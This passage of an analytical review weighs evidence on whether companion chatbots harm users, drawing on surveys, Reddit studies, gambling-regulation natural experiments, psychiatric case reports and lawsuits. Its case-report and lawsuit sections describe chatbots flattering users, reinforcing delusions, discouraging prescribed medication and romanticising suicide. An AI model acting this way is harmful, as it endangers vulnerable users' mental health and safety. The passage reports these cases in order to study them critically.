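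But heavy users and people with high wellbeing were less likely to return. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each standard deviation of extra use at the start, and by about 27% for each standard deviation of extra wellbeing. The study therefore lost many of its happiest heavy users, whose experience would be the best evidence that heavy use can be harmless.

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the two averages cover different groups. The first includes all 1,182 people, while the second includes only the 439 who returned, who had lower wellbeing to begin with. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that people became less satisfied.

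Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to deal with this problem. They used data from the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning. From that chance they calculated an extra number, which is larger for people who seemed unlikely to return, and added it to the equations for wellbeing. The number should account for any systematic difference between people who were likely to return and those who were not.

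The correction works best when it uses something that affects whether people return but has no separate effect on their wellbeing. The most plausible candidate is the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, since people with more experience were much more likely to come back. This is not ideal, because people who spend their days filling in online surveys may have less company than others. A correction based on the first survey also can't fully account for later events, such as a breakup that made someone leave Prolific and talk to a chatbot more. The researchers acknowledge that unobserved differences may remain.

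### Studies that test both directions

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested whether using AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts that use. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had recently used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

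The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by arguing that the broader measure captures a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, while feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Fewer than half of the participants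 completed all four surveys.

Hedrih reports that people who had been through a major life event did not go on to use chatbots more. This weakens a common alternative explanation, that events such as a breakup or a move to a new city cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

A randomised trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Reverse causation cannot explain this result, but the result may not apply to companion chatbots because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks.

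Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese vocational students three times in one semester and found mixed results. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the middle of the semester were less lonely at the end, but no such link appeared between the first two surveys. Students who felt more supported also became more anxious about social situations in both periods, and anxious students tended to become lonelier.

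Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later among students with strong support from friends and family, but Hu found no detectable link among those with little human support. If that is right, companions do least for the people who seem to need them most. However, Hu could not get a reliable result from a model designed to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so the findings may partly reflect existing differences between students who feel supported by a chatbot and those who don't.

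### Reddit posts before and after Replika

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed existing Reddit posts instead of surveying people. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything those users had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. Software then estimated what proportion of the posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

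This is a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial without random assignment. The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had posted similarly often, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress beforehand. They used three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and other Reddit users. They then calculated a difference in differences:

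effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among comparison users)

Lasting differences between the groups cancel out, because someone who was always gloomy is gloomy both before and after.

Compared with the other groups, the share of Replika users' posts that expressed loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the share that expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The relative increases look larger, at 63–106% for loneliness and 28–52% for suicidal thoughts, because such posts were rare to begin with. The users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign.

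These results are worrying, but they are weak evidence that Replika caused the change. The method removes only those differences between people that stay the same over time. If people look for a companion when their lives start to go wrong, their posts would become gloomier anyway. The date they started using Replika is also uncertain, since someone may use it for months before mentioning it on Reddit. A person who joins a Replika forum also gains a sympathetic place to talk about loneliness, so their language could change even if their feelings did not.

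For product design, the study's most useful finding is that loneliness and suicidal language rose more among Replika users than among people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots. A general interest in chatbots therefore cannot explain the result. Either companion chatbots affect users differently from general chatbots, or they attract people whose lives are about to get worse.

### How attachment develops during use

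People do not always start out looking for a companion. Among the 331 people in the Character.AI study who were still using chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavy use at the start predicted more use for company later, even after the researchers controlled for how much people initially used chatbots for company.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people also commonly stumble into emotional dependence on general chatbots. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset, gets a kind reply and is more likely to confide in the chatbot next time. They cite new figures from the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which people who had daily personal conversations became 11.6% more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI and 10.3% less inclined to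 discuss them with a human. People who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed.

The paper proposes that regulation cover general chatbots and track how people's habits change over time, not just what happens in a single conversation. Its figures support this, but they measure people's stated preferences, and preferring to discuss some problems with a chatbot is not necessarily a harm.

Attachment may also carry over from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 companion users and then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. Their views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the generic chatbot.

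Redesigning companion apps alone might not prevent attachment, since users might form similar bonds with whatever chatbot is available. But everyone in the experiment already had an AI companion. They may have had a lifelong tendency to bond with machines, or they may have learned the habit from an app designed to encourage it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people who had never used an AI companion.

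### What the timing implies for prevention

These studies mostly show who uses chatbots more, not who later comes to harm, which makes early identification of vulnerable users harder to defend. Loneliness predicts social use of chatbots, but most lonely users may be fine. The Association for Psychological Science reports that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, so a company that identified such users would not know whether to encourage them to use its chatbot less.

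The evidence supports the case against screening people only once. Some people drift into using chatbots for companionship later, and many of the gamblers who came to harm had looked safe at the start. Risk can also fall. Currie and colleagues cite an American study in which only one in 11 problem gamblers was still classified as one seven years later.

These studies support changing the product only indirectly. If chatbot use does make people lonelier, something about the product or the time it takes up must be responsible, but the studies cannot identify which feature. Everyone in the Character.AI study used the same service, and Folk and Dunn grouped all social use of chatbots together. Neither study could compare designs, just as a study of Rose's imaginary country, where everyone smoked, could not compare smokers with non-smokers.

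A chatbot company could run a much better study by surveying new users on the day they sign up, before they become attached to the chatbot, and then every month, even if they delete the app. If it also gave different users different versions of the chatbot, it could compare how well product design and loneliness at sign-up predict who is worse off a year later.

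## What happened when products or rules changed

Governments and companies usually change a product for everyone on the same day rather than randomising, so researchers have to work out afterwards what difference the change made. These natural experiments follow real customers, including the heavy users whom short trials leave out, over months or years. But other things change during that time too, so gambling may fall after a new rule for unrelated reasons.

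Researchers also have to track whether people switch to other products. A gambler who swaps slot machines for online poker may be no better off, even though slot machine spending has gone down.

### Norway bans banknotes, then removes the machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. Turnover more than tripled from 8.6 billion kroner in 2001 to 27.8 billion in 2005, according to *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits*, a follow-up study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on the machines, and the private operators challenged this in court. While the case continued, the government banned the machines from taking banknotes from July 2006. People could still gamble as much as they liked, but only with coins.

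For *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, Hansen and Rossow (2010) surveyed about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 each year from 2004 to 2006. Pupils' gambling did not change significantly between 2004 and 2005, which suggests that it was not already falling before the ban. In 2006, after the ban, pupils played slot machines 20% less often, and the proportion with a gambling problem was 20% lower. They also gambled 10% less often overall, so they had not simply moved to other games. The ban added friction, as sludge does, but to a harmful action instead of a beneficial one.

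The effect on adults was less clear. *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) reports that slot machine turnover and calls to the gambling helpline fell after the banknote ban, but that problem gambling among adults did not change.

Norway removed the machines altogether in the summer of 2007. To see what people played instead, Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, combined telephone surveys of 28,251 people from 2005 to 2018. They estimated the share of people who had tried each type of gambling in the past year:

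| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% |

The three increases add up to about two percentage points, compared with a fall of 17 points for slot machines. Even if former slot players accounted for all the increases, most did not take up these alternatives. But the surveys counted people, not money, and a few heavy gamblers could have moved a lot of spending to foreign websites. Response rates were also very low, at 10% in June 2010.

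### Whether the heaviest players cut down

The total consumption model predicts that light, moderate and heavy gamblers will all gamble less when average gambling falls. Kesaite and colleagues found only three original studies of the model in gambling, including the Norwegian school survey.

Hansen and Rossow (2012), in *Does a reduction in the overall amount of gambling imply a reduction*, asked whether heavy players cut down along with everyone else. Psykologtidsskriftet's *Forbud mot spill gir Samfunnsgevinst* (2012), a summary of Hansen's doctoral thesis on adolescent gambling, reports that play fell among young people who gambled a little, moderately and a lot. This result supports the case for population-wide prevention. However, a 16-year-old who plays slot machines every day may find it easier to stop than someone who has done so for 20 years.

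Adults seem to have cut down too. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 slot machine players from shortly before the removal to a few months after it. The players gambled less afterward and had fewer gambling problems, and even the most active ones cut down. They also played other gambling games less, perhaps because a trip to the machines had often led to other gambling.

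Some of these people would have cut down anyway, because a study that recruits current slot players will catch some of them at the peak of their gambling. SINTEF surveyed people in 2007 or 2008 and again in 2009. About two-thirds of those at risk of a gambling problem in the first survey had become regular gamblers with no sign of one by the second.

SINTEF's interviews also give a less encouraging picture of people with serious problems. It advertised in newspapers for people with a current or past gambling problem, and 22 of the 29 it interviewed had played slot machines. Five had quit before the machines were removed. Nine stopped or cut down considerably because of the removal, and some said they could now go about in public without being drawn to a machine. The other eight gambled as much as before or more, on online slots, bingo machines, online poker or bingo.

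The interviews are too few to show what proportion of problem gamblers the removal helped. But they show that removing a product can free some people from a serious problem while others find a substitute. Many interviewees wanted better treatment, a form of targeted prevention that would have helped the people for whom the removal did not work.

### Calls for help and rates of problem gambling

Calls to Norway's gambling helpline fell by nearly 70%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. Gambling revenue fell by only 33%. Engebø and colleagues see this as indirect support for the total consumption model, in which a modest cut in average gambling can produce a much larger cut in excessive gambling. The difference could also arise if slot machines were more harmful than other games.

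Helpline calls are an imperfect measure of harm because, as Rossow points out, interest in a helpline may fade after its launch. Treatment records are also imperfect. Science Norway reports that slot machine players fell from a majority of patients in a Bergen study to a third after the machines were removed. This shows that patients' games had changed, but not that fewer people needed treatment.

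Surveys of problem gambling should be a better measure, but their results conflict. SINTEF found that 0.7% of people had a gambling problem in 2007 and 0.8% in 2008. It calculated that the surveys could detect a change only if the rate roughly halved or doubled, so they could easily have missed a fall of a third and are weak evidence that the removal failed. In other surveys, the share of people with a PGSI score of 3 or more fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 4.3% in 2007 and 3.6% in 2008. Methods and populations differed somewhat between those surveys, which could explain part of the decline.

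Norsk Tipping began installing new machines in 2009, about a fifth as many as before, and players had to use a personal card that capped their losses. Rossow reports that turnover, helpline calls and adult gambling problems all rose again, though not to their earlier levels. This looks like strong evidence that the machines had caused harm, because problems fell after the machines were removed and rose after new ones were installed.

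However, the increase seems too large for the new machines alone to explain. The share of people scoring 3 or more on the PGSI rose by 0.8 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, but only about 1.5% of people played the machines in those years. The machines could explain the whole increase only if more than half of their players had developed problems. Chance, differences between the surveys or the growth of online gambling probably explain some of it.

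The improvement may not have lasted either. The rate was down to 3.0% in 2013 but back up to 4.5% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, the share of gamblers who gambled online rose from 26% to 58%. The evidence is strong that Norway reduced gambling, and reasonably good that it reduced harm for several years. But removing one dangerous product did not protect people from online gambling.

### What Finland's comparison groups add

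Norway changed the rules everywhere at once, so researchers had no unaffected region to compare it with. Finland happened to have one during the pandemic. From November 2020 to May 2021, slot machines stayed open in the district of North Savo but closed in neighbouring districts. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) compared North Savo with Central Finland, where the machines stayed closed longest. The closure cut the total amount people staked by around 40%, and they did not stake significantly more online.

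When the slot machines reopened, gambling returned to the same level as in North Savo. Several months without them had evidently not broken the habit. Temporarily suspending a chatbot feature might also have only temporary effects.

Buri and colleagues also used individual players' records to study shops and bars that lost their slot machines in 2022 and 2023. Players moved about two-thirds of the money they had staked on those machines to other slot machines, but their total gambling fell by 5.9%. The 20% of players who gambled most switched partly to other kinds of games, but even they gambled less in total.

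The records cover only the state monopoly. About half of Finland's online gambling takes place on foreign sites, which heavy gamblers are particularly likely to use, so the study could have missed some switching to those sites. Searches for online casinos did not surge during the pandemic closures, but search data are only a rough check.

The danger that people will switch to another product is greater when a rule leaves a close substitute available. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* reports that after Italy cut the number of one type of gambling machine by 35%, the number of a more addictive type rose by 7%.

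### The £2 limit in British betting shops

In April 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic roulette and casino machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. *FOBTs* (2022), a post on a blog critical of the policy, calls this a de facto ban because hardly anyone wants to play the machines for such small stakes. Opponents had warned that problem gamblers would switch to other machines or go online.

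The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) give the yield of each product, which is players' losses net of winnings. In the first year, the yield from the terminals fell by 99%, or about £1.2 billion. The yield from the next most lucrative type of machine rose by £435 million, and that from online gambling rose by £426 million.

By these figures, switching replaced at most about 72% of the losses on the terminals. This rough ceiling assumes that the other products would not have grown at all without the new limit, so that every extra pound came from former terminal players. The true figure is probably lower, because online gambling had been growing for years. The pandemic closed betting shops for the last 11 days of the period, but that is too short to change the estimate much.

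*Online Slots Stake Limit* (2023), an impact assessment by the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), found no large-scale move to other machines or to online gambling after the limit, although it later mentions "migration to B3 gaming machines" as a side effect. It also found the effect on harm unclear. The department did no further evaluation because the 2020 lockdowns made later data too hard to interpret. So the limit almost certainly reduced losses on machines, but nobody knows how many people it saved from serious harm.

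### Britain's limits on online slots

Online slots still had no legal maximum stake, but in October 2021 Britain had already banned spins faster than 2.5 seconds and losses disguised as wins, which had misled players in experiments. DCMS reports that the share of recent players who had at least sometimes spent more than they could afford fell from 56% before these design changes to 48% afterwards. The drop is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and many companies had adopted some of the rules a year earlier.

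A £5 limit on each spin took effect on 9 April 2025, followed by a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. The limits apply to everyone in each age group, but the government mainly wanted to stop people who were already in trouble from losing very large amounts. The 2.4% of players whose accounts companies rated as medium or high risk placed 37.4% of stakes over £10.

The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits:

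| Measure | Change over the year | Depends on how companies count sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per session | Fell from £4.01 to £3.82 | Yes |
| Spins per session | Fell from 136 to 124 | Yes |
| Sessions over an hour | Fell 12% to 8.9 million | Yes |
| All sessions | Rose 18% to 202 million | Yes |
| Total yield | Rose 12% to £773 million | No |
| Total spins | Rose 7% to 25.1 billion | No |
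| Average monthly active accounts | Rose 6% to 4.8 million | No |

Supporters of the limits can point out that people lost less per session and had fewer very long sessions, which is roughly what the government wanted. Opponents can reply that players lost more money in total and that the limits may just have spread their gambling over more sessions. People who want stricter rules can cite the same rise in total losses as evidence that £5 was too high.

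The session figures are weak evidence because some companies changed how they measured sessions during the year. Suppose a woman gambles for 35 minutes, takes a short break and gambles for another 35 minutes. If her gambling company used to ignore short breaks but now ends a session at each one, it would once have recorded one session of more than an hour and will now record two shorter ones. The number of sessions doubles, the loss per session halves and the long session disappears, though her gambling hasn't changed. All the session figures in the table moved in the direction such a change would produce.

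The other figures are more reliable, and they offer little sign that the average player lost less. The average monthly loss per account (yield divided by accounts) rose from about £51 to about £54 over a year, and the yield per spin rose by about 5%. Inflation explains part of both increases. The limits' small effect on the averages is unsurprising, because even high-risk accounts had placed 87% of their stakes below £2.

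Total yield might have grown faster without the limits, but a rise of 12% is close to the earlier trend. Online slots yield nearly doubled between the years to March 2016 and March 2022, growing by about 11.5% a year. For the full year, Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, similarly reports that online casino yield, which includes slots, rose by 14.8% while online betting fell by 6.6%.

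The limits could still have protected the heaviest losers. The impact assessment cites an estimate that 1% of accounts provided over 40% of slots yield. If those accounts had lost a tenth less in early 2026, everyone else would have had to lose about 27% more for the total to rise by 12%. That seems unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the published totals, and smaller benefits would be harder to detect. DCMS said it would judge the policy partly by the average session loss of people at risk of harm, a figure the Gambling Commission's release does not give.

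### The official evaluation

The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating the slots limits and several other reforms for the government. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, describes interviews, diary studies, surveys of gamblers and companies, and an analysis of data from several operators. The Gambling Commission says the survey of gamblers has reached more than 5,000 people and that the researchers will repeat it. The commission planned to publish a report by the end of 2026, and in May the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the findings would come out later in the year. The report does not seem to have appeared as of 5 December.

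The evaluation would fill a large gap in the research. Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 160 articles for *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* and found little evidence about which measures reduce harm across a population. But Sutcliffe warns that the evaluation will not show definitively whether the reforms as a whole worked.

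The lower limit for young adults is unusually easy to test well, because people aged 24 and 25 are very similar but 24-year-olds can stake only £2, while 25-year-olds can stake £5. If the limit works, large losses should have fallen more among 24-year-olds after May 2025, and their spending on other games should not have risen by the same amount. Companies know their customers' ages, so they already have the data for this comparison.

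### Sudden changes to chatbots

Chatbot companies have also made abrupt changes, but researchers have mostly studied how upset users were. In February 2023, Luka stopped its Replika companions from doing erotic role-play. Users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like someone else.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reactions to the update. People who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn the old version and value the new one less. In further experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The study is good evidence that a company can distress users by changing a companion's behaviour, but it does not show whether they were better or worse off six months later.

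In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many people valued for its warmth, with GPT-5. After an outcry, it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Lai (2026) analysed nearly 1,500 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people relied on the model for work, while others regarded it as a companion. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Such posts can show why people objected but not how common the distress was, because users who didn't mind the change, or were relieved by it, had little reason to join a campaign. No published study appears to have measured users' loneliness or mental health before and after either withdrawal.

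Character.AI made the change that most resembles Norway's removal of slot machines. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it capped their daily chat time, first at two hours and then at less. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters.

No outcome study of this change seems to exist either. Character.AI's own records could not show whether the ban helped teenagers, because a ban on chatting will reduce their recorded chats regardless, just as the £2 limit reduced spending on betting terminals. Researchers would need to know whether those teenagers slept more and saw more of their friends, or moved to another companion chatbot or lied about their age.

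### Telling withdrawal from the effects of less exposure

Taking a chatbot feature away can hurt people at first and help them later. Suppose removing a feature makes attached users 10 points lonelier for a month, then leaves them 2 points less lonely than if they had kept it. A survey after two weeks would show only harm, and the benefit would take five more months to make up for the first month. People who joined after the change would skip the withdrawal, so the average result would improve as they replaced earlier users.

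But the later benefit may never arrive. Distress at losing a companion shows attachment, but it doesn't show that the companion was harmful, since people also grieve for relationships that were good for them. If the companion was a lonely man's main source of comfort, he may stay worse off. For someone who is suicidal, even a short period of intense distress could be dangerous, so withdrawing a companion carelessly would not be justified even if users eventually did better on average.

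Gamblers reacted differently when Norway removed slot machines. In SINTEF's survey, more than half of the 35 people who had played at least once a week were pleased that the machines were gone. Many of them seem to have wanted to gamble less and found it easier without the temptation. Researchers could ask companion users whether they are pleased with a change several months after it, when the shock has worn off.

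The closest evidence on whether less exposure helps is the trial in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants. But those users had agreed to a short break. Losing a companion chatbot permanently and without warning could have a very different effect.

Luka accidentally made a better study possible. In March 2023 it gave erotic role-play back to people who had joined Replika before 1 February, but not to those who joined later. People who signed up in the last week of January were probably much like those who signed up in the first week of February. Comparing these two groups a year later could have shown whether the feature helped or harmed new users, and the grief of people who had spent years with a companion would have had little effect on the results.

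## Case reports, clinical records and lawsuits

Suicide and psychosis are too rare for trials and surveys of chatbot users to measure. Most of the evidence linking them to chatbots comes from doctors' case reports and families' lawsuits.

A single case can show one way harm can happen or that a safeguard failed. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal man to go ahead, the chat log proves the failure, whatever he does next. But the log can't show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended without harm. It also can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

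### Cases with chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no history of psychosis. Short of sleep after a long period on call, she asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned her that it could never replace him, but later told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

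The log is good evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the delusion. However, the woman was also taking a prescribed stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later she became psychotic again, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep on a trip. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but this time it had done little to encourage the delusions. So encouragement was probably not necessary for the second episode, although the first episode may have made her more susceptible.

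Pierre and colleagues suggest better "AI literacy" as one form of prevention, but this patient already understood how language models work. In *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter replying to the case report, Jutla blames the whole idea of "AI" that surrounds these products.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept a total of about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his psychosis.

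The case is better evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment. ChatGPT discouraged the patient from taking his prescribed antipsychotic, and he refused it, citing a chatbot's advice. Some doubt remains, because he also stopped taking the drug weeks later, when his care plan restricted his use of chatbots.

*From Digital Companion to Suicide Facilitator* (Ozcosar, Köse and Kulacaoğlu Öztürk, 2026) describes a case from Turkey in which a 27-year-old man with recurrent depression made his first suicide attempt after a ten-day conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini first directed him to emergency hotlines, but later romanticised suicide and wished him goodbye. The main problem was therefore Gemini's later responses to a user it had already treated as being at risk, rather than a failure to identify him as vulnerable.

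The order of events differs between cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a psychotic 13-year-old girl whose thousands of chatbot messages began three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever when she arrived, which raises the possibility of a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed him with psychosis. His chatbot use may have made treatment harder, but it is unlikely to have started the illness.

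A review, *Characterizing the spiral*, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused someone's delusions.

### What health records add

Researchers can search the records of a whole hospital system instead of waiting for a doctor to write up a striking case. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched mental health notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to see what part the chatbot had played. A team at Aarhus University searched Danish psychiatric records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and looked for any kind of possible harm:

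| | Tennessee | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Patients whose records were searched | 215,712 | 53,974 |
| Patients with possible harm | 28 (psychosis only) | 38 (any kind) |
| Share of all patients | 0.013% | 0.07% |

The Danish cases included 11 patients with delusions, or 0.02% of the total, and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. So the two studies found similar rates of delusions. But both rates include only cases that clinicians happened to record, since nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". The figures could also be too high, because some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

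All the Danish patients were already receiving psychiatric care. In Tennessee, 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

These figures support targeted prevention less than they seem to, because 17 of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis. A programme that protected only people with a known psychotic illness would have missed most of the 28. A programme for everyone with a history of outpatient treatment would have included 24 of them, along with a huge number of people who were in no danger.

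The study also cannot show that earlier treatment raises the risk. Everyone in it had received mental health care, and a history of outpatient treatment was about as common among psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly (16 of 17). First episodes were much rarer in that group (three of 17). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially susceptible when psychosis is just beginning. Alternatively, clinicians may ask more about a patient's recent life when trying to explain a first episode.

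Product design may matter too. Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) appeared in the notes after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering users. But that period made up 57% of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout. To separate the model's effect from that growth, researchers would need to know how many patients used each chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app's chatbots passed themselves off as real people, and even as a lover, and that the app was dangerous by design. She relied partly on strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if it took reasonable care.

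According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that strict liability did not apply because an app is software, not a tangible good. It also argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Futurism quotes her ruling on the speech defence that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

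It is easy to tell whether a missing age check is a defect or expression, but much harder to tell with simulated affection, because that design choice consists almost entirely of words.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The companies then agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the app's influence against his other difficulties. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five wrongful-death suits settled that month.

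### Raine v. OpenAI

The argument about prior risk is much more explicit in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that its memory, displays of empathy and constant agreement made him dependent on it. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to release the model sooner.

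The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That number is hard to interpret, because messages urging someone to call a crisis line also mention suicide. A more informative allegation is that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued.

In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. It also blamed misuse, citing terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned bypassing its safeguards.

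Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But the other facts the company cites can support either side. The more than 100 referrals show that the safeguard often worked, but also that the product repeatedly responded to signs of danger and then continued the conversation. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict as of early December 2026.

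### When the injured person was already vulnerable

Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, which Wisconsin's highest court decided in 1891, a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate whose leg was already injured. The classmate lost the use of the leg, and the boy who kicked him was liable for all of the harm, although the kick would hardly have bruised a healthy leg.

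The rule concerns how much harm a wrongdoer must pay for and doesn't make the conduct wrongful. The fact that peanut butter can kill someone with an allergy doesn't make it defective, though its maker may have to warn people if enough of them are allergic. So someone suing a chatbot company must still show that the design was defective or that the company was careless.

In these lawsuits, a user's vulnerability matters if the company could have foreseen it. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can hardly call such users unforeseeable. Foreseeing what a particular person will do is harder. In a suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument may be harder to make against the plaintiff in Law360's *Calif.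 Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, who says he told ChatGPT about his delusions.

Plaintiffs in design cases often also point to a safer version that the company could have sold. The trial by Kirk's group could help them, since it found that colder chatbots produced less attachment and were just as helpful, though it did not test whether they prevent suicides. In TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero suggests that courts may come to treat emotional dependence itself as a product defect. Many more users could then sue, but courts would need a way to tell dependence from ordinary enjoyment.

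Causation is another limit. A family must normally show that the defect more likely than not contributed to the death. Suppose a feature multiplies the risk of suicide by *r*. If statistics are the only evidence, the chance that the feature was responsible for any one death among its users is:

(*r* − 1) / *r*

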